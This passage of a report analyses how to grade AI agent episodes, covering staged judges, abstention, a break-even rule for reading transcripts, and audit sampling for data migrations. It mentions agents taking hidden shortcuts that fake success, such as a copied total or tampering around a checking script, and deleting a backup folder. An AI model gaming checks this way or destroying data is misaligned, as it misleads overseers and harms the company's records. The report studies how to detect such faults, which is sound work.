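| Stages 1 and 2 | Not given | 78.5% | 5.4 | 532 |
| Stages 1 and 3 | Not given | 80.5% | 18.4 | 1,603 |
| All three stages | 92.9% | 83.1% | 11.9 | 1,218 |

The table shows roughly what each stage contributes, but not how accurate the full judge's verdicts are at each stage, because each row describes a separate set-up. Probing the environment adds 4.6 points of accuracy and more than doubles the judge's output. A judge that can't look back at earlier screenshots probes more and writes more, but is still less accurate.

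The prescribed order improved accuracy more than it saved money. When the judge had all the tools but no instructions about stages, accuracy fell to 80.8% and output fell slightly, to 1,137 tokens. On episodes by a weaker agent, the staged version was more accurate and slightly cheaper.

The staged judge still passed about 12% of the episodes that humans had labeled as failures, compared with about 23% for the judge that saw only the last screenshot. These rates follow from the published precision and recall.

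The third stage matters because the screen often doesn't show the evidence needed to grade a task. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Reward Agent*, sorted 321 desktop tasks by where that evidence was. Only 40 could typically be judged from the visible interface. Another 192 required opening a file the agent had made, and 89 depended on settings or other hidden states.

Checking the final state first can take fewer tokens than starting with what is visible. *VeriCUA* used about 39,000 tokens to explore the final state of a phone but 150,000 to 208,000 to explore a recording of a web task. The tasks were different, but the result is plausible because one database query can replace a long search through screenshots. For the migration, comparing the records in the two databases takes almost no compute and should come before anyone looks at the transcript.

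Probing also requires that the environment is still in the state the agent left. A test phone can be restored from a saved copy in about 15 seconds, but a company's live database changes as soon as someone else uses it. The judge could accidentally destroy evidence, so *VeriCUA* allows only a fixed list of read commands and compares the relevant files before and after the checks.

### Letting the judge abstain

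A judge that can abstain gives the company a list of episodes to pass to a person. *VeriCUA* abstains when its evidence doesn't show whether a requirement was met. The error counts below follow from its published rates.

| Test | Episodes | Received a verdict | Verdicts that were right | False acceptances | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phones) | 74 | 82% | 95.1% | 3 | 0 |
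| OSWorld (desktops) | 361 | 78% | 88.7% | 28 | 4 |
| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | 169 | 70% | 91.6% | 7 | 3 |

A person who settled every abstention correctly would have to examine about 140 of the 604 episodes and would bring overall accuracy to between 91% and 96%. But 45 wrong verdicts would remain, and 38 of them are false acceptances. (About 18 of the 28 on OSWorld seem to be mistakes in the benchmark's own script, so the true number is probably nearer 20.)

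Running more passes with the same judge reduces abstentions but does not necessarily remove false acceptances. On a separate set of phone episodes, three combined passes gave a verdict in 78% of cases, and adding a fourth pass that could inspect images raised this to 87%. Both setups produced two false acceptances.

Exploration also wastes tokens on easy episodes. On 1,019 recordings with human labels, a single call to Gemini 3 Flash was right 87.0% of the time. *VeriCUA*, which used the same model and more than 345,000 tokens per recording, was right 87.2% of the time. Exploration raised accuracy from 57.0% to 70.4% on the 284 hardest recordings, so the single call must have done better on the other 735, with about 99% right against 94%. Part of this pattern may reflect how the hard set was chosen, but it suggests using exploration only for difficult episodes, if the company can recognise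 them.

### When reading on is worth the cost

Suppose an episode has passed the checks so far. Let p be the chance that it has a hidden fault, d the chance that the next check finds the fault, L the loss from missing it, and r the cost of the check. If the company stops, its expected loss is p × L. If it reads on, its expected cost is

r + p × (1 − d) × L.

Reading on is cheaper when

p × d × L > r.

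For example, if 2% of passed migrations have a hidden fault that costs $2,000, and a reader finds 90% of such faults, reading a transcript is worth up to $36. Paying a person $60 to spend an hour reading it is too expensive, but a model that finds fewer faults for less than a dollar could easily be worth it.

L should include only the loss that finding the fault can still prevent. If the agent has permanently destroyed data, L may be small even though the damage is enormous. The deleted backup is different because the company can make a new backup before it needs one.

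Both p and d also change as grading proceeds. After a model has read a transcript and found nothing, a fault is less likely, and a second reading by the same model may well miss whatever the first missed. The d in the rule is the chance of finding faults that all the earlier checks missed.

The cost of false alarms belongs in r. A model might cost $0.60 per transcript but wrongly flag one in 20 sound migrations. If a person needs 15 minutes to clear each flag, the false alarms add about $0.75 per transcript, which is more than the cost of the reading itself.

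### One thousand migrations under four policies

Suppose 1,000 migrations have passed an automatic check of the end product, at $0.10 per check. The judge marks 900 as confident passes and 100 as doubtful ones. Hidden faults exist in 18 of the confident passes (2%) and 12 of the doubtful ones (12%), and each undetected fault costs $2,000.

The figures in this example are invented. A person takes an hour to read a transcript, which costs $60, and finds 90% of faults. A model reads one for $0.60, finds two thirds of faults and wrongly flags 5% of sound migrations. A person then checks each flag for $15 and correctly decides whether the fault is real.

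| Policy | Grading cost | Faults found, on average | Loss from missed faults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at the end product | $100 | 0 of 30 | $60,000 | $60,100 |
| A person reads the 100 doubtful transcripts | $6,100 | 10.8 of 30 | $38,400 | $44,500 |
| A model reads all 1,000 and a person checks its flags | $1,730 | 20 of 30 | $20,000 | $21,730 |
| A person reads all 1,000 | $60,100 | 27 of 30 | $6,000 | $66,100 |

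Having a person read everything finds the most faults but costs more overall than doing no further checking. A person's reading costs $60 and prevents an expected loss of $216 on a doubtful episode and $36 on a confident one, so by the break-even rule it is worthwhile only for doubtful episodes. A model's reading costs about $1.50, including the time spent on its flags, and prevents an expected loss of about $27 on a confident episode.

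Combining the two middle policies, with a person reading the doubtful transcripts and the model reading the rest, costs about $21,880 in total, slightly more than using the model for everything. A person would find 10.8 of the 12 faults in the doubtful group, but the model would find 8, and the extra 2.8 aren't quite worth $6,000. The two totals are so close that a small change in any value would reverse their order.

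The ranking depends most on two assumptions: the cost of a missed fault and the share of faults the model finds. If a missed fault cost more than about $8,300, having a person read everything would be the cheapest of the four policies. If the model found only a tenth of the faults, its policy would cost about $55,500, and having a person read the doubtful transcripts would be better. Real detection rates vary widely. The model judge tested in *Claw-Eval* found only a little over half of the safety violations.

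### Faults in episodes that nobody doubts

The second policy can't find any of the 18 faults in the confident passes, however carefully the person reads. A judge is unsure when the evidence it sees is unclear, but a hidden shortcut produces clear evidence of success. In the migration, the totals match to the last cent, so a judge that compares them has no reason to abstain. It would probably be less sure about an honest agent that rounded its figures.

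The same thing happens on a smaller scale inside the judge that Zhan and colleagues built. A small model checks each claim first and passes it to a larger model unless the small model is more than 99% confident in its verdict. This avoids about 40% of the calls to the larger model. On a set of scientific claims, the small model was that confident about 111 and wrong about 11 of them. Those 11 never reached the larger model, so it could not have corrected them, however accurate it was. Overall accuracy didn't suffer, because the larger model makes mistakes too.

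The company can estimate how many faults are getting through by having a person read a random sample of the confident passes in full. If the person reads 60 of the 900, each fault found represents 15. Two faults would suggest about 30 in the whole group, or slightly more because the reader misses some.

The 60 readings cost $3,600 and find about one fault on average, which saves about $2,200, so they lose money as a way of catching faults. Their main value is in estimating p, which the company needs to apply the break-even rule. One batch gives only a rough estimate. With 18 faults among the 900, the reader would find none about a third of the time, and 60 clean readings are compatible with more than 40 faults. The company can pool results from several months as long as the agent and the task stay much the same.

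Random readings are a slow way to measure d, because 60 of them turn up so few faults. It works better to plant known faults, such as a copied total or a deleted folder, in 50 test migrations and count how many the model flags. This measures only how well the model detects those particular faults, so the company would still need the random readings to estimate how common faults are in real work.

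The sample has to come from all the passed episodes, including those on which every judge agrees. *VeriCUA* describes an audit of 814 recordings in which a second model reviewed only the 81 where *VeriCUA*'s verdict contradicted the benchmark's label. The second model agreed with *VeriCUA* on 51, agreed with the benchmark on 20, and was unsure about 10. Reviewing only disagreements is useful for finding bad labels, but it can't detect a failed episode that both the benchmark and *VeriCUA* passed. The reader also shouldn't know the earlier verdict, which could sway them as it seems to have swayed the Universal Verifier's annotators.

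Cui and colleagues had people examine every episode that the benchmark's scripts had passed, about 200 of them by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found no false acceptances. The reviewers were checking whether the agent had completed each task, so they might not have noticed a shortcut. Two annotators also agreed that 34 of the roughly 159 episodes the scripts had failed were successes. In one, the agent had named a photo "Mount Huashan.jpg", which wasn't on the script's list of accepted names. A company that audits only its passes could be throwing away many good episodes without noticing, so it should read a few of the failures too.

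### The cheapest checks first

Some checks of the transcript cost so little that the company can run them on every episode. Li and colleagues use formulas that measure, for example, how narrowly the agent focuses on relevant files and how often it repeats a failing command. Scoring 258,134 transcripts with these formulas would cost an estimated 10 to 20 cents in computing time, compared with about $18,600 with GPT-4o.

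The formulas chose training examples nearly as well as GPT-4o did. A coding agent trained on the formulas' top 1,024 picks solved 27.6% of the test tasks, compared with 28.4% for GPT-4o's picks and 24.8% for random ones. Each version was trained only once, so the difference between the formulas and GPT-4o could easily be chance. But the formulas reward tidy work, which can include harmful actions such as deleting a backup folder.

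For the migration, the company would do better to compare the folders before and after the episode and search the transcript for the checking script's name. Both checks cost a fraction of a cent, and a person then needs only a few minutes to see what happened at step 134. The company would have to think of these checks in advance, so it would still need the model's full reading and the random audits to catch faults it didn't foresee.
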